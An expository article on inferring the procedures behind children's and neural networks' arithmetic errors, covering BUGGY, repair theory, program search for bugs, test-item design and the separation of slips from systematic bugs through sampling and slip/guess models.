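# Diagnosing neural network algorithms from their systematic error patterns

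## How wrong answers can reveal a procedure

Error-pattern diagnosis means working out how a person or machine solves a kind of problem from the exact wrong answers they give. Educational researchers had catalogued children's arithmetic mistakes since at least the 1920s. In the 1970s, researchers in the United States made the idea more precise by writing faulty arithmetic procedures as computer programs and checking whether a program's answers matched a child's. The same inference now also applies to trained neural networks, which get sums wrong too. Nobody wrote down the method a network follows, so its mistakes are a natural place to look for one.

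The University of Melbourne's *Example completed diagnostic test for subtraction*, a page for teachers, sets out six children's answers to the same ten problems. One child got two right and eight wrong:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 212 | 314 | 275 | 503 | 61 | 257 | 215 | 348 | 379 | 239 |
| Child's answer | 212 | 314 | 325 | 697 | 141 | 357 | 225 | 452 | 421 | 361 |

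All ten answers follow from one rule, which is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Under that rule 253 − 118 comes out as 145, because the child works out 8 − 3 in the ones column instead of borrowing to make 13 − 8. A teacher who only marked the answers right or wrong would score them two out of ten and conclude that the child was careless or lost.

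Readers can check this against the table. In item 4, suppose the upper digit is larger by 6 in the hundreds column, while the lower digit is larger by 9 in the tens and by 7 in the ones. The correct answer is then 600 − 90 − 7 = 503, but a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 697, which is what the child wrote. Item 8 works the same way (400 − 50 − 2 = 348, and the child wrote 452), and so do the other six.

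The two right answers matter as much as the eight wrong ones. The rule gives a correct result whenever no upper digit is smaller than the digit beneath it, so if the diagnosis is right, the child should correctly solve every problem that needs no borrowing. An error on one of those problems would have been evidence for carelessness over the rule, since a careless child can go wrong anywhere.

A more telling pair of problems comes from *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983), a study of how pupils learn written arithmetic. Some pupils, when they need to borrow and find a zero in the next column, skip the zero and borrow from the column beyond it. Such a pupil should answer 305 − 117 with 98 instead of 188. The same pupil should answer 315 − 117, which differs by only one digit, with 198, which is correct. A diagnosis that predicted the first answer but not the second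 would be a bad one, however many errors it explained.

VanLehn also distinguishes this from the vaguer descriptions that teachers often use. For example, "has not mastered borrowing across zero" predicts which problems the pupil will miss, but not what the pupil will write.

### BUGGY and the whole-test standard

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, built a system called BUGGY that does this matching by computer, and published their account of it in 1978. Its core is a "procedural network" (unrelated to neural networks), which breaks subtraction into small subprocedures, such as setting out the problem, finding a column's difference, borrowing, and turning a zero into a nine, each written as runnable code. The network also contains faulty versions of these subprocedures. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and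 colleagues, 1977), an earlier report on the system, gives an average of two or three faulty versions for each. When a faulty version replaces the correct one, the program subtracts as a child with that fault would, on any problem. For 15300 − 9522, where the right answer is 5778, smaller-from-larger gives 14222, and the 1977 report lists about twenty other wrong answers produced by various faults.

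Each such fault is a bug, a small, precisely defined change to a correct procedure that produces the same kind of wrong answer whenever the changed step is used. The correct procedure with the bug in it is a candidate procedure, meaning a fully specified set of steps, right or flawed, that gives one answer for each test item. Diagnosis means running many candidates on a test and seeing which reproduces the child's answers.

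Some errors are slips rather than bugs. A pupil or adult who knows how to subtract will occasionally write 7 − 3 = 5. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes a slip as something a person does without intending to. For a machine, the definition has to leave out intention, so a slip becomes an occasional failure to carry out a procedure that the machine otherwise follows correctly.

Brown and Burton ran BUGGY on a subtraction test that 1,300 pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken, some 20,000 items in all. Collins (1978), in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning*, reports that about 40% of the pupils used an essentially correct procedure, about 40% made systematic errors, and about 20% made errors that the program classed as random. The most common bug, found in 107 pupils, was to change a zero to a nine when borrowing from it but not go on to borrow from the next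 column, so that 103 − 45 becomes 158. Smaller-from-larger came second, with 54 pupils. Many other bugs were rarer, and VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that 76 subtraction bugs were observed in later, larger samples.

Brown and VanLehn set a strict standard for saying that a child has a bug. The bug had to generate the child's exact answers to an entire test, which they argued leaves very little room for coincidence. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose each of the eight wrong answers in the table above could have been any of ten equally likely wrong answers. Then the chance that one rule, fixed in advance, would match all eight by luck is one in a hundred million. A lucky match becomes more likely if the researcher tries thousands of rules and keeps the best, but it remains very unlikely.

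A game that Brown and Burton built on the system shows what can go wrong with a looser standard. The program picks a bug and shows an example, and the players set it further problems. When they think they have found the bug, they must answer five test problems as the program would. One team of teachers saw 17 + 5 = 13 and 18 + 6 = 15. They decided that when a column came to more than nine, the "student" added the carry digit to the units digit and wrote down the total. This fits the first problem, since 7 + 5 is 12 and 1 + 2 is 3. But on 21 + 39 their rule gives 51, and the program answered 15. On a later problem, 51 + 1707, it answered 21. The "student" was adding up all the digits in each problem, which also gives 13 and 15 on the first two, so those answers could not show the teachers that their rule was wrong.

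By Brown and Burton's figures, however, BUGGY found no systematic fault in about a third of the pupils who were making substantial errors. *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, which compared such programs with clinical assessment of individual children, reports that the programs, working only from the children's answers, failed to diagnose about half of them. It also found that error-pattern diagnosis was unrelated to the richer clinical picture, and it recommended the clinical approach. These findings are a serious concern for the method, although failing to diagnose half the pupils does not by itself make the diagnoses of the other half wrong.

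If a faulty procedure fits a child's test, we know only that it gives the child's answers on those items. Other evidence is needed to show that the child carries out its steps. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, insists that bugs are a notation for systematic errors and do not explain them. Pupils' bugs can appear and disappear within a single sitting. Repair theory, which he developed with Brown to explain where bugs come from, treats many of them as improvised patches on an incomplete procedure, so the faulty procedure that fits a test may exist only in the observer's description.

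### From children to trained networks

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers in this function so that it predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from what came before. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a run of digits. A model might read 15300 as 153 followed by 00, so its input may not be divided into the columns a child uses in written arithmetic.

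At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can always take the most likely token, which in principle gives the same answer to the same question every time, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities to see how the answers to one question vary. The researcher can also ask for the answer immediately or let the model write out its working first (often called a chain of thought). The model may well solve the problem differently with written working than without it, so a diagnosis made in one setting may not hold in the other.

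Researchers inferring children's subtraction procedures from their errors could start from the correct procedure, which was known because schools taught it. Brown and VanLehn found that nearly all systematic errors were minor departures from it. American schools of the time taught subtraction in a sequence of about ten lessons over three years, whereas a network gets no such sequence. Networks do learn from examples, and VanLehn argued in 1985 that pupils mostly learn arithmetic in a similar way, by generalising from worked examples, with the teacher's explanations playing only an indirect part. But a network need not end up near the schoolbook method, work column by column, or have a single method at all.

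### Three hypotheses about a network

The network may have learned a correct general algorithm, a single procedure that handles every input by the same steps, but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out. Its error rate should then depend much more on the number of steps than on which digits are in the problem. If each column goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the network gets a three-column problem right 97% of the time and a twenty-column problem right about 82% of the time. If its answer to one problem is sampled repeatedly, the wrong answers should vary, and the right answer should be the most frequent.

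Another is a flawed general algorithm, which also applies one procedure to every input, but with a bug in it. Apart from slips, errors occur only on items that use the faulty step, and the procedure determines the digits of each wrong answer. Length matters only because a longer problem has more chances to use that step. BUGGY was built to find this kind of algorithm.

The network may also have no single procedure. A heuristic ensemble is a set of many narrow rules, each covering some inputs, whose combined outputs determine the answer. One rule might favour totals between 60 and 78 when both numbers are in the thirties, and another might favour an odd last digit when an odd number is added to an even one. Researchers have found parts of networks, including individual neurons, that behave much like such rules. An ensemble's errors should be patchy, because different rules cover different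 problems. It can get one problem right and a very similar one wrong, even though both call for the same written steps. Its wrong answers can be partly right, with a correct last digit or about the right size, and no short procedure should reproduce them all.

We cannot distinguish these three hypotheses from correct answers, because each can account for any item the network gets right. The overall score helps little. In three-digit subtractions where the upper number has the larger hundreds digit and the other digits are random, the bug that skips over zeros causes errors only when the upper tens digit is 0 and the ones column needs a borrow. This happens in 4.5% of problems (10% × 45%), so a solver with that bug scores 95.5%. A solver with a flawless procedure who slips on 1.5% of columns also scores about 95.5%, as does an ensemble whose rules fail to cover 4.5% of the problems. On a test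 made up only of problems where the ones column borrows from a zero, the buggy solver scores 0% and the slipping solver still scores about 95.5%. The ensemble's score depends on whether its rules happen to cover that sort of problem, which we can't know beforehand.

If a model gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated, that is evidence against a slip, but an ensemble can also produce this pattern. The same fault on other items that share only the suspect step points to a bug.

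If a candidate procedure reproduces every answer on a varied test, that is strong evidence for a general algorithm, or at least something that behaves like one. Failing to find such a procedure is much weaker evidence for heuristics, since the right one may not have been written yet. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. They thought so too at first, until they noticed how many 1s there were in his answers. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit, so 2975 + 1828 gave 3191. He did the same in multiplication. Yet he got 17 + 8 right, and they guessed that he did small sums another way, perhaps by counting on his fingers. If so, he had both a consistent bug and a special-case method. A test with only a few large sums might have missed the bug.

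## Writing candidate procedures and choosing test items

A diagnosis can only identify a procedure that someone has written down or that a computer can assemble from given parts. The boy who wrote down his carry digits seemed to be answering at random until someone thought of the procedure he was using. Researchers have collected candidate procedures by hand from pupils' work, derived them from a theory of how procedures go wrong, and had computers search for programs that fit a pupil's answers. They then need test problems on which the candidates give different answers.

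### Collecting bugs by hand

Brown and VanLehn describe how their group ran BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, on several thousand pupils' tests and then studied by hand the ones that the programs could not explain. When they worked out a new bug, they added it to BUGGY's catalogue. By 1980 they had 89 subtraction bugs and were finding few new ones.

Some of these bugs are so odd that nobody would have thought of them without seeing a child's work. When borrowing, one pupil took 2 instead of 1 from a digit, but only if the digit below it was a 2, so 83 − 29 came out as 44. Another changed a 1 to a 10 instead of a 0 when borrowing from it, which gives 414 − 277 = 237.

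Such a catalogue doesn't explain why these bugs exist and others don't. Brown and VanLehn called it an "extensional, ad hoc theory of bugs", meaning a list of cases in whatever notation could express them. It also grows quickly once pupils have more than one bug. VanLehn describes a pupil who skipped over zeros when borrowing and also wrote the digit itself instead of 0 when the upper and lower digits were equal. The second bug explains why the pupil answered 34 − 14 with 24, although the problem requires no borrowing. With 89 bugs there are 3,916 possible pairs, and a program has to try many of them before it can classify a pupil's answers as random.

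*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) extended this approach beyond subtraction. It drew 101 documented mistakes, from primary arithmetic to early algebra, from 67 works on mathematics education and encoded each as a program that produces the wrong steps and the wrong answer. One mistake is to treat √(a² + b²) as a + b, which leads a pupil to say that someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north is 11 blocks from the start in a straight line.

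The library has 498 templates for generating problems, so the same bug can appear in a bare calculation and in a word problem. Each template includes constraints that force the bug to show. For a borrowing bug, the generator picks the numbers digit by digit and makes the upper digit smaller than the lower one in the column where the borrow should happen. Chen and colleagues estimate that the templates can produce over a million different problems.

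They used the library to test whether nine language models could predict a pupil's answer to a new problem after seeing one of that pupil's worked mistakes. The models were right 40% of the time when the new problem came from a different template, although they solved 66% of problems correctly when asked only for the answer. These scores measure how well the models recognise children's bugs, not which procedures the models use themselves. A researcher could, however, use the library's programs as candidates for those procedures.

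The candidates should include more than children's bugs, because a child subtracts from right to left, while a language model usually writes the leftmost digit of its answer first. When it answers 305 − 128 without written working, it has to choose the 1 in 177 before writing anything about the other columns. It might therefore use a procedure that no child is likely to use, such as working out each digit from only that column and the one immediately to its right, which would miss any borrow that starts further away.

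### Deriving bugs from a theory

Brown and VanLehn developed repair theory to explain why pupils have the bugs they do. The theory starts from the correct subtraction procedure, which they wrote as twelve rules. One rule is to borrow when the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, and another is to reduce the digit being borrowed from by one. Under a special rule for zeros, the pupil changes the zero to a nine and borrows from the next column.

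Brown and VanLehn then delete a rule to represent a pupil who hasn't learned that part, though they don't claim that the pupil once knew the whole procedure and forgot some of it. Suppose the missing rule is the one for borrowing from zero and the problem is 305 − 128. The ones column needs a borrow, so the pupil uses the ordinary rule and tries to take one from the next digit, which is 0. The pupil has reached what Brown and VanLehn call an impasse, where the procedure requires a step that the pupil believes is impossible.

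A computer program would stop here, but a child taking a test usually does something to keep going, which Brown and VanLehn call a repair. The repairs on their list are simple and have little to do with subtraction as such: skip the step, do it in a different place, use a similar step instead, and so on. Each of them turns the same gap in knowledge into a different wrong answer:

| Repair | What the pupil does | Answer to 305 − 128 |
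|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Makes the 5 into 15 but takes nothing from any other column | 187 |
| Move left | Takes one from the 3 instead of the 0 | 87 |
| Use a similar step | Adds one to the 0, as when carrying in addition | 197 |
| Back up, then swap | Abandons the borrow and works out 8 − 5 | 183 |
| Quit | Stops working on the problem | none |

A pupil has to make a second repair to get 87. After borrowing from the 3, the pupil reaches the tens column, finds 0 − 2, and has to borrow from the same digit again. Pupils rarely see a digit reduced twice in a worked example, so this may look wrong to them.

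Brown and VanLehn use the term "critic" for a sense that something looks wrong. Other critics are the rules that an answer shouldn't have a blank in the middle and that each column of the answer should have only one digit. A critic can cause an impasse, as it does here, or rule out a repair. For example, a pupil stuck on a column could skip it and leave a gap, but the critic against blanks rules this out.

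Not all bugs need a repair. A pupil who knows to change the zero to a nine but lacks the rule to continue borrowing never gets stuck, and answers 277. This bug was the most common in Brown and Burton's sample.

The theory must also avoid generating procedures that no child would use. Brown and VanLehn call these star-bugs, after the asterisk that linguists put before sentences no native speaker would say. One star-bug comes from deleting the ordinary rule for borrowing while keeping the special rule for zeros. The result borrows properly only when it borrows from a zero, and it gives 3075 − 1298 = 2787. This is implausible because pupils learn the ordinary case first. Brown and VanLehn therefore added a principle that forbids deleting a general rule while keeping its special case.

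Star-bugs matter because, without a penalty for generating nonsense, a program could generate every known bug by producing every possible procedure. The weakness of this safeguard is that the list of star-bugs depends on the judgement of experts who diagnose children's errors, since no one can observe that a bug will never occur.

The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was a star-bug, one was correct subtraction, and ten were procedures that nobody had observed. By Brown and VanLehn's count, six of the bugs it predicted turned up in pupils' work within three months of their first test of the theory. But it generated only 21 of the 89 known bugs, a shortfall they called "rather severe". They could raise the number of known bugs it generated to 43 by letting pupils get stuck in more situations, such as whenever the upper digit is 0. They did not adopt this change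 because they had picked the situations to fit the data. The enlarged version generated about 180 procedures, and they didn't know how many were star-bugs.

Some of the missing bugs seem to come from what pupils were taught. VanLehn discusses pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column, so that 365 − 109 gives 166 instead of 256. The textbooks he examined introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. These examples fit both the correct rule and the leftmost-column rule, and some pupils learned the latter. They also fit a rule of always borrowing from the tens column, which no one had seen a pupil use. So the rules that fit the examples are good candidates, but learners may not adopt all of them.

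This reasoning applies to networks too. A researcher who knows that a training set contains only short problems can look for wrong rules that would give correct answers on all of them and add those rules to the candidates.

### Bugs that change from day to day

Repair theory predicts that a pupil who improvises around a gap in their knowledge may improvise differently next time, and so have one consistent bug on Monday and a different consistent bug on Wednesday. Brown and VanLehn call this bug migration. They had assumed that a child's bug would be as permanent as a bug in a computer program, and they write that their first reaction to evidence of migration was "shock and disbelief".

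The theory also limits which bugs can replace each other. A pupil who answers 305 − 128 with 187 on one day might answer 87 on another, because both answers come from repairs to the same impasse. The theory predicts that the pupil won't switch to 277, because the bug that produces it comes from a different missing rule and involves no impasse.

Brown and VanLehn call it tinkering when a pupil switches repairs during a single test. VanLehn's *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* reproduces the test of a pupil who was unsure where to borrow from when a problem had more than two columns. The pupil borrowed without reducing any other digit on three problems, from the correct column on the next two, and from the leftmost column on seven of the later ones. No single bug fits this test, but not knowing where to borrow from explains nearly all of it.

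Tinkering may explain why programs failed to diagnose some pupils. DEBUGGY gives no diagnosis to a pupil who tinkers, because no bug fits the whole test. Brown and VanLehn found a few such pupils by examining a small part of their data by hand, but they didn't report how common tinkering was. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) started from the programs' known failure to diagnose about half of children. It criticized the programs for using only final answers and looked for other ways to measure what a child knew. The undiagnosed half probably also includes children whose bugs weren't in the catalogue and children who made too many slips for any bug to fit.

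Networks are unlikely to make repairs the way children do, since they always produce a next token and so never get stuck. But a network could still behave inconsistently on one type of problem while handling the others well, so it helps to group candidates by the step they get wrong. If a network's answers to problems like 305 − 128 are a mixture of 187, 87 and 197, no single candidate will fit well, but the group will.

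### Searching for a program that fits

A computer can also construct candidate procedures from a pupil's answers, without a list of known bugs. The system in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) takes one pupil's answers to at least three problems and looks for a short program that produces the same answers.

The researchers supply a set of basic operations for each topic, such as adding two digits, taking one from a number, or choosing the smaller of two values. For each digit the pupil wrote, the system lists the ways to get that digit from the other numbers on the page. An 8 might be 2 + 6, 4 × 2, or 4 + 6 − 2. The system then looks for loops and conditions that could connect these operations, such as repeating a step in every column. Finally, it keeps the possibilities that work for all of the pupil's problems.

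One pupil in the examples reduced fractions by dividing the larger number by the smaller, dropping the remainder, and writing the result above the larger number. For 3/8 this would give 2/8. The system found a program that reproduces the pupil's answers using one condition, which checks whether the top or bottom number is larger.

Feldman and colleagues tested the system on work from 296 pupils in 17 American classrooms. They classified 13% of the work as containing a clear systematic mistake, and the system reproduced the answers in 86% of those cases. The 86% is not comparable with the finding that older programs diagnosed about half of children, because it excludes work without a clear systematic mistake.

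They also checked whether the system had found the right explanation, and report that 77% of the programs at least partly matched a known misconception and 53% matched one exactly. The others may describe bugs that no one had catalogued, or may happen to give the same answers for a different reason. Three problems provide little evidence for choosing between these possibilities.

The system can only find short procedures that use the operations it has, which is a serious limit for networks. If the researcher supplies only operations on single digits, the search can't discover that a network estimates the size of the answer, or that it treats 305 as one unit. If the search finds nothing, the network may have no procedure, or the researcher may have supplied the wrong operations.

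The three approaches work well together. When no known bug fits the answers, a program search can suggest an explanation, which the researcher can then add to the library. Brown and VanLehn's group found such explanations by hand. Any new candidate should have to predict the network's answers to problems that weren't used to find it, since a large enough library will fit some tests by chance.

### Problems on which the candidates disagree

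A problem helps to identify a procedure only if the candidates give different answers to it. The table shows seven candidates' answers to four subtraction problems. The last candidate is the network-specific one described earlier, which detects a borrow only if it starts in the column immediately to the right.

| Candidate | 378 − 125 | 365 − 128 | 305 − 128 | 305 − 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 253 | 237 | 177 | 197 |
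| Subtract the smaller digit from the larger | 253 | 243 | 223 | 203 |
| Change zero to nine, don't continue borrowing | 253 | 237 | 277 | 297 |
| Skip over the zero and borrow from the next column | 253 | 237 | 87 | 107 |
| Add ten to the column, take nothing from the zero | 253 | 237 | 187 | 207 |
| Borrow across the zero but change it to ten, not nine | 253 | 237 | 187 | 1107 |
| Notice a borrow only from the next column | 253 | 237 | 177 | 297 |

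All seven candidates give the same answer to 378 − 125 because it needs no borrowing, so a right answer doesn't help us identify which one the solver uses. A test should still include some problems like this, because a wrong answer would mean that the solver made a slip or uses a procedure that isn't in the table.

Of the six faulty procedures, only subtracting the smaller digit from the larger gives a wrong answer on 365 − 128. The problem 305 − 128 differs by one digit, but it separates correct subtraction from five of the six. Correct subtraction gives 177, smaller-from-larger gives 223, changing the zero to nine without continuing to borrow gives 277, and skipping over the zero gives 87.

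The problem 305 − 128 leaves two pairs of candidates tied. Two different bugs both give 187, and the solver that only looks one column away matches the correct procedure's answer, 177. The tens column, 0 − 2, needs a borrow of its own, so this solver correctly takes one from the hundreds. In 305 − 108, the tens column is 0 − 0, which needs a borrow only because the ones column has already taken one. The solver misses this and answers 297 instead of 197. The two problems together separate all seven candidates, although neither does so alone.

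Random problems are an inefficient way to find these differences. The two bugs that both give 187 differ only when the ones column needs a borrow and both tens digits are 0, which happens in 0.45% of random three-digit subtractions (45% × 10% × 10%). It is much better to run all the candidates on a large set of possible problems, then choose a small set on which every pair of candidates disagrees several times.

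A test needs several problems on which the candidate procedures predict different answers, because any one answer might be a slip. These problems should also use different digits. If a network gets 305 − 128 wrong but solves 402 − 135 and 706 − 249 correctly, the trouble is unlikely to be a general bug with zeros. Brown and VanLehn warn that even expert teachers find it extremely difficult to devise a highly diagnostic test, and they wanted tests short enough for a child to finish in one sitting. A network doesn't get tired, so a researcher can give it thousands of problems, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

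To add an eighth candidate procedure to the table, a researcher has to work out its answers to all of the problems. If they all match another candidate's answers, the test needs new problems that distinguish the two procedures. If no problem can distinguish them, the procedures always give the same answers, and only evidence from inside the network could tell them apart.

### Getting errors from a network that makes few

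A capable language model may make far fewer subtraction mistakes than a child who is learning. If a model answers 99.8% of three-digit subtractions correctly, a thousand problems will produce about two errors, which is too few to compare candidate procedures. Researchers can get more errors by changing the test or the network, but each change affects what they are diagnosing.

The simplest change is to use longer problems, which give both slips and bugs more chances to appear. At an error rate of 0.1% per column, about 0.3% of three-column problems would go wrong, and about 4% of forty-column problems. But in a forty-digit subtraction, the network has to match up digits that are far apart in the text, and it might lose its place or leave a digit out, which are errors unrelated to how it subtracts. One check is whether it makes the same error in short problems with the same pattern of digits.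 Another is to lengthen the problem with columns that need no borrowing. If errors increase as much as they do in other long problems, length is probably the cause.

Arithmetic is usually harder for a language model when it has to answer without writing out its steps. When it writes them out, it can solve a problem one column at a time and read back what it has written. Otherwise it has to do the whole calculation internally, or at least enough of it to choose the first digit. Errors made this way are evidence only about that internal calculation, not about how the model calculates when it writes out its steps, as people often let it do.

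Many models can use a calculator or run code. A researcher studying a model's own arithmetic has to turn these tools off, since otherwise the answers come from ordinary software. A model using a tool can still copy a number incorrectly or enter the wrong operation, but these mistakes show how it uses the tool rather than how it subtracts. A diagnosis made without tools may therefore have little bearing on how often the model with tools makes mistakes.

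Problems that the model gets right can also be informative. Suppose the model gives 177 a probability of 97% and 277 a probability of 2% when asked for 305 − 128. The answer is correct, but the runner-up is what a particular bug would produce. If the same bug predicts the runner-up on hundreds of other problems, this is evidence that something like it influences the model. If the runners-up are usually close to the right answer, such as 176 and 178, the model may be relying partly on a rough estimate of size.

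This method gets information from every problem, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. If the model writes its answer one digit at a time, the second most likely first digit isn't necessarily the start of the second most likely answer. It is safer to compute the probability of each candidate's complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. More importantly, the model would rarely give its second most likely answer. That answer might come from a faulty rule that the rest of the network nearly always overrides, so it is weak evidence about the procedure behind the model's actual answers.

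Finally, a researcher may be able to test earlier versions of the same network. Developers often save copies during training, called checkpoints, and the early ones make more mistakes. Testing them is like testing children partway through their lessons. In one study that VanLehn cites, 49% of third-graders had a stable subtraction bug, compared with 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. A network may similarly lose a faulty procedure that it followed at an early checkpoint. Because a checkpoint is a different network from the finished one, its errors show how the network developed rather than how it works now.

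A bug found in any of these ways leads to a prediction about the unmodified model. If the runners-up or the early checkpoints suggest that a network fails to continue borrowing after a zero, its rare mistakes on ordinary three-digit problems should occur mostly on problems with a zero in the tens column, and the wrong answers should usually be too large by 100. The researcher can write tens of thousands of such problems, run the model on them under normal conditions, and check whether its few wrong answers fit the prediction.

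## Telling slips from bugs

A network with a bug will make some mistakes that the bug doesn't explain, and a network with a correct procedure will still get some problems wrong. A researcher who wants to fit a procedure to the errors has to work out which errors are slips. This is fairly easy with a child, who will usually get the problem right on a second try after a slip, but a network's second try may be identical to its first.

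### What a slip is when the answer never changes

Without sampling, a network always picks its most likely token, so one that wrongly answers 305 − 128 with 167 will give that answer every time, unless small rounding differences in the hardware change it. A slip therefore can't mean a failure that happens on some tries at the same problem and not on others.

A slip can be defined as an error that depends on details of the problem that the candidate procedure ignores. Suppose the network gets 305 − 128 wrong every time but solves dozens of other problems that need a borrow across a zero. Something about the digits in 305 and 128 causes the error, but no step of subtraction treats those digits differently from any others, so the error is a slip.

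Whether an error counts as a slip therefore depends on which candidates the researcher has written down. If someone later finds that the network fails whenever the upper number is a multiple of 5, those errors stop being slips and become evidence for a rule about multiples of 5.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, use the word "error" in this way. They point out that the numbers a network computes just before it picks a token don't depend on how randomly it picks, so they leave the sampling setting out of their analysis and treat errors as random over the possible problems.

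With sampling on, the network's answer to the same question can vary, so a slip can also have its ordinary meaning of an error made on some attempts but not others. An error can fit one meaning of "slip" and not the other. If a network gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 51%, it gets the problem wrong every time with sampling off and about half the time with sampling on.

### Asking the same question many times

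Suppose a researcher samples 100 answers to 305 − 128 from each of three networks. The first gives 277 every time. The second gives the correct answer, 177, sixty times and 277 forty times. The third also gives 177 sixty times, but its other forty answers are all different.

Statisticians can separate the consistent part of such errors from the scattered part. They write each answer as a list with a 1 for the number given and a 0 for every other number. The error of one try is the squared distance between its list and the right answer's list, which is 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaging the hundred lists gives the network's typical answer. The squared distance from this average to the right answer's list is the bias (strictly, bias squared), and the average squared distance from the individual tries to the average is the variance. The bias and variance add up to the average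 error.

| Answers in 100 tries | Average error | Bias squared | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277 every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 177 sixty times, 277 forty times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 177 sixty times, forty different wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 80% |

The middle row shows a weakness of this measure. A network that gives a known bug's answer forty times out of a hundred may be switching between two procedures, much as some of Brown and VanLehn's pupils tinkered during a test. But the variance share puts it closer to the network with scattered errors than to the one with a pure bug, so researchers should also look at the wrong answers themselves.

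Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of large models in this way to find out whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, on tasks including science questions, general-knowledge questions and programming problems. Their main formula uses logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar results with the squared-distance version.

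Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models wrote more working. Since models tend to write more on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared different answers to the same question. Among answers with more working than the median for that question, variance made up a much larger share of the error, but accuracy was about the same as for the shorter answers. If the errors came from slips that pile up step by step, the longer answers should have been wrong more often, but their wrong answers were mainly more scattered. Perhaps long working is a sign that the model has no strong leading answer, rather than a cause of its errors.

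They also collected 320 answers to each science question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. This suggests filtering out slips by taking the most common of many answers to each problem, then looking for bugs in the answers that are still wrong. In the table, this would correct the second and third networks, but the first would still answer 277.

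Errors that aren't bugs can survive the filter. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time, even though no procedure produces the error. A slip caused by the particular digits in a problem will also survive. With sampling off and a fixed prompt, every error counts as bias, whatever its cause.

### Asking nearly the same question

To catch slips of this kind, the researcher has to change the question in ways that don't affect the candidate procedure, for example by rewording "305 − 128 =" as "What is 305 minus 128?" If the answer changes with sampling off, the error depended on the wording, which no subtraction procedure uses. Hägele and colleagues similarly varied the worked examples in the prompt between tries on the science and general-knowledge questions, so some of the variance they measured comes from the prompt and not from sampling.

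A researcher can also keep the wording and change the digits, as long as the same columns need a borrow. Suppose the researcher writes 60 three-digit problems with a borrow across a zero. A network with a bug in that step should get nearly all of them wrong. A network that follows the correct procedure but slips on 2% of columns should miss about 6%, or three or four problems. A heuristic ensemble might miss 20, and mostly the same 20 when the wording changes. That result would fit neither a bug in borrowing across zeros nor a low rate of slips.

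Comparing total scores is not enough for this test, because two runs can have the same accuracy and fail on different problems. Raju and Netrapalli found after some early experiments that the worked example in their addition prompt contained a typo. Two models did about as well with the typo as without it, but this doesn't show whether their individual errors stayed the same.

### Slip and guess parameters

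Psychometricians, who study how to measure ability from test answers, have a standard model for this problem. It is called DINA, for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The test designer first lists the skills that each item requires. The model assumes that a person who has all the skills for an item gets it right except for an occasional slip, and that a person who lacks any of them gets it wrong except for an occasional lucky guess. If s is the item's slip parameter and g its guess parameter, then

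P(right answer) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 for a person who has all the required skills and 0 for anyone else. The formula gives 1 − s in the first case and g in the second.

Suppose a test has five problems that need a borrow across a zero. A solver who has the skill slips on 6% of such problems, and one who lacks it guesses 2% of them correctly. Getting three right is about 390 times as likely for a solver who has the skill as for one who lacks it, while getting only two right is about twice as likely for a solver who lacks it. Under these assumptions, two errors in five are almost certainly slips, but three could be slips or a bug.

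DINA only uses whether each answer is right. It treats 277, 187 and 87 as the same failure on 305 − 128, although they point to different bugs. It would also count some systematic correct answers as guesses. For example, the procedure from the last section that detects a borrow only from the next column lacks the full skill but consistently answers 305 − 128 correctly.

For networks, a list of candidate procedures makes more sense than a list of skills. The researcher can then assume that a solver gives its procedure's answer with probability 1 − s and some other answer the rest of the time. Slips can occur with buggy procedures as well as correct ones. Estimating s normally takes answers from many people, but a researcher with a single network could estimate it from problems on which all the candidates give the same answer, such as those that need no borrowing.

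### The independent-slip law

Suppose that a problem has n steps where a slip could happen, that the chance of a slip at each one is p, and that a slip at one step makes a slip at another no more or less likely. The solver gets the problem right only by avoiding a slip at every step. Each step goes well with probability 1 − p, so the accuracy is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02 and n = 15, this is 0.98^15, or about 74%. It falls to 55% with 30 steps and 30% with 60.

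The law also predicts how often the first error will fall at each step. The first error falls at step k if the solver gets the first k − 1 steps right and then slips, which has probability (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p. In this geometric distribution, a solver that has made no error so far always has the same chance of slipping at the next step. In the 15-step example, about 7.7% of the failed attempts first go wrong at step 1 and about 5.8% at step 15, so the first errors are spread almost evenly. Errors after the first are less useful, because the steps that follow a mistake start from a wrong number or position.

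A bug, by contrast, makes a solver fail on every problem that uses the faulty step, and the first error always appears in the first column that uses that step.

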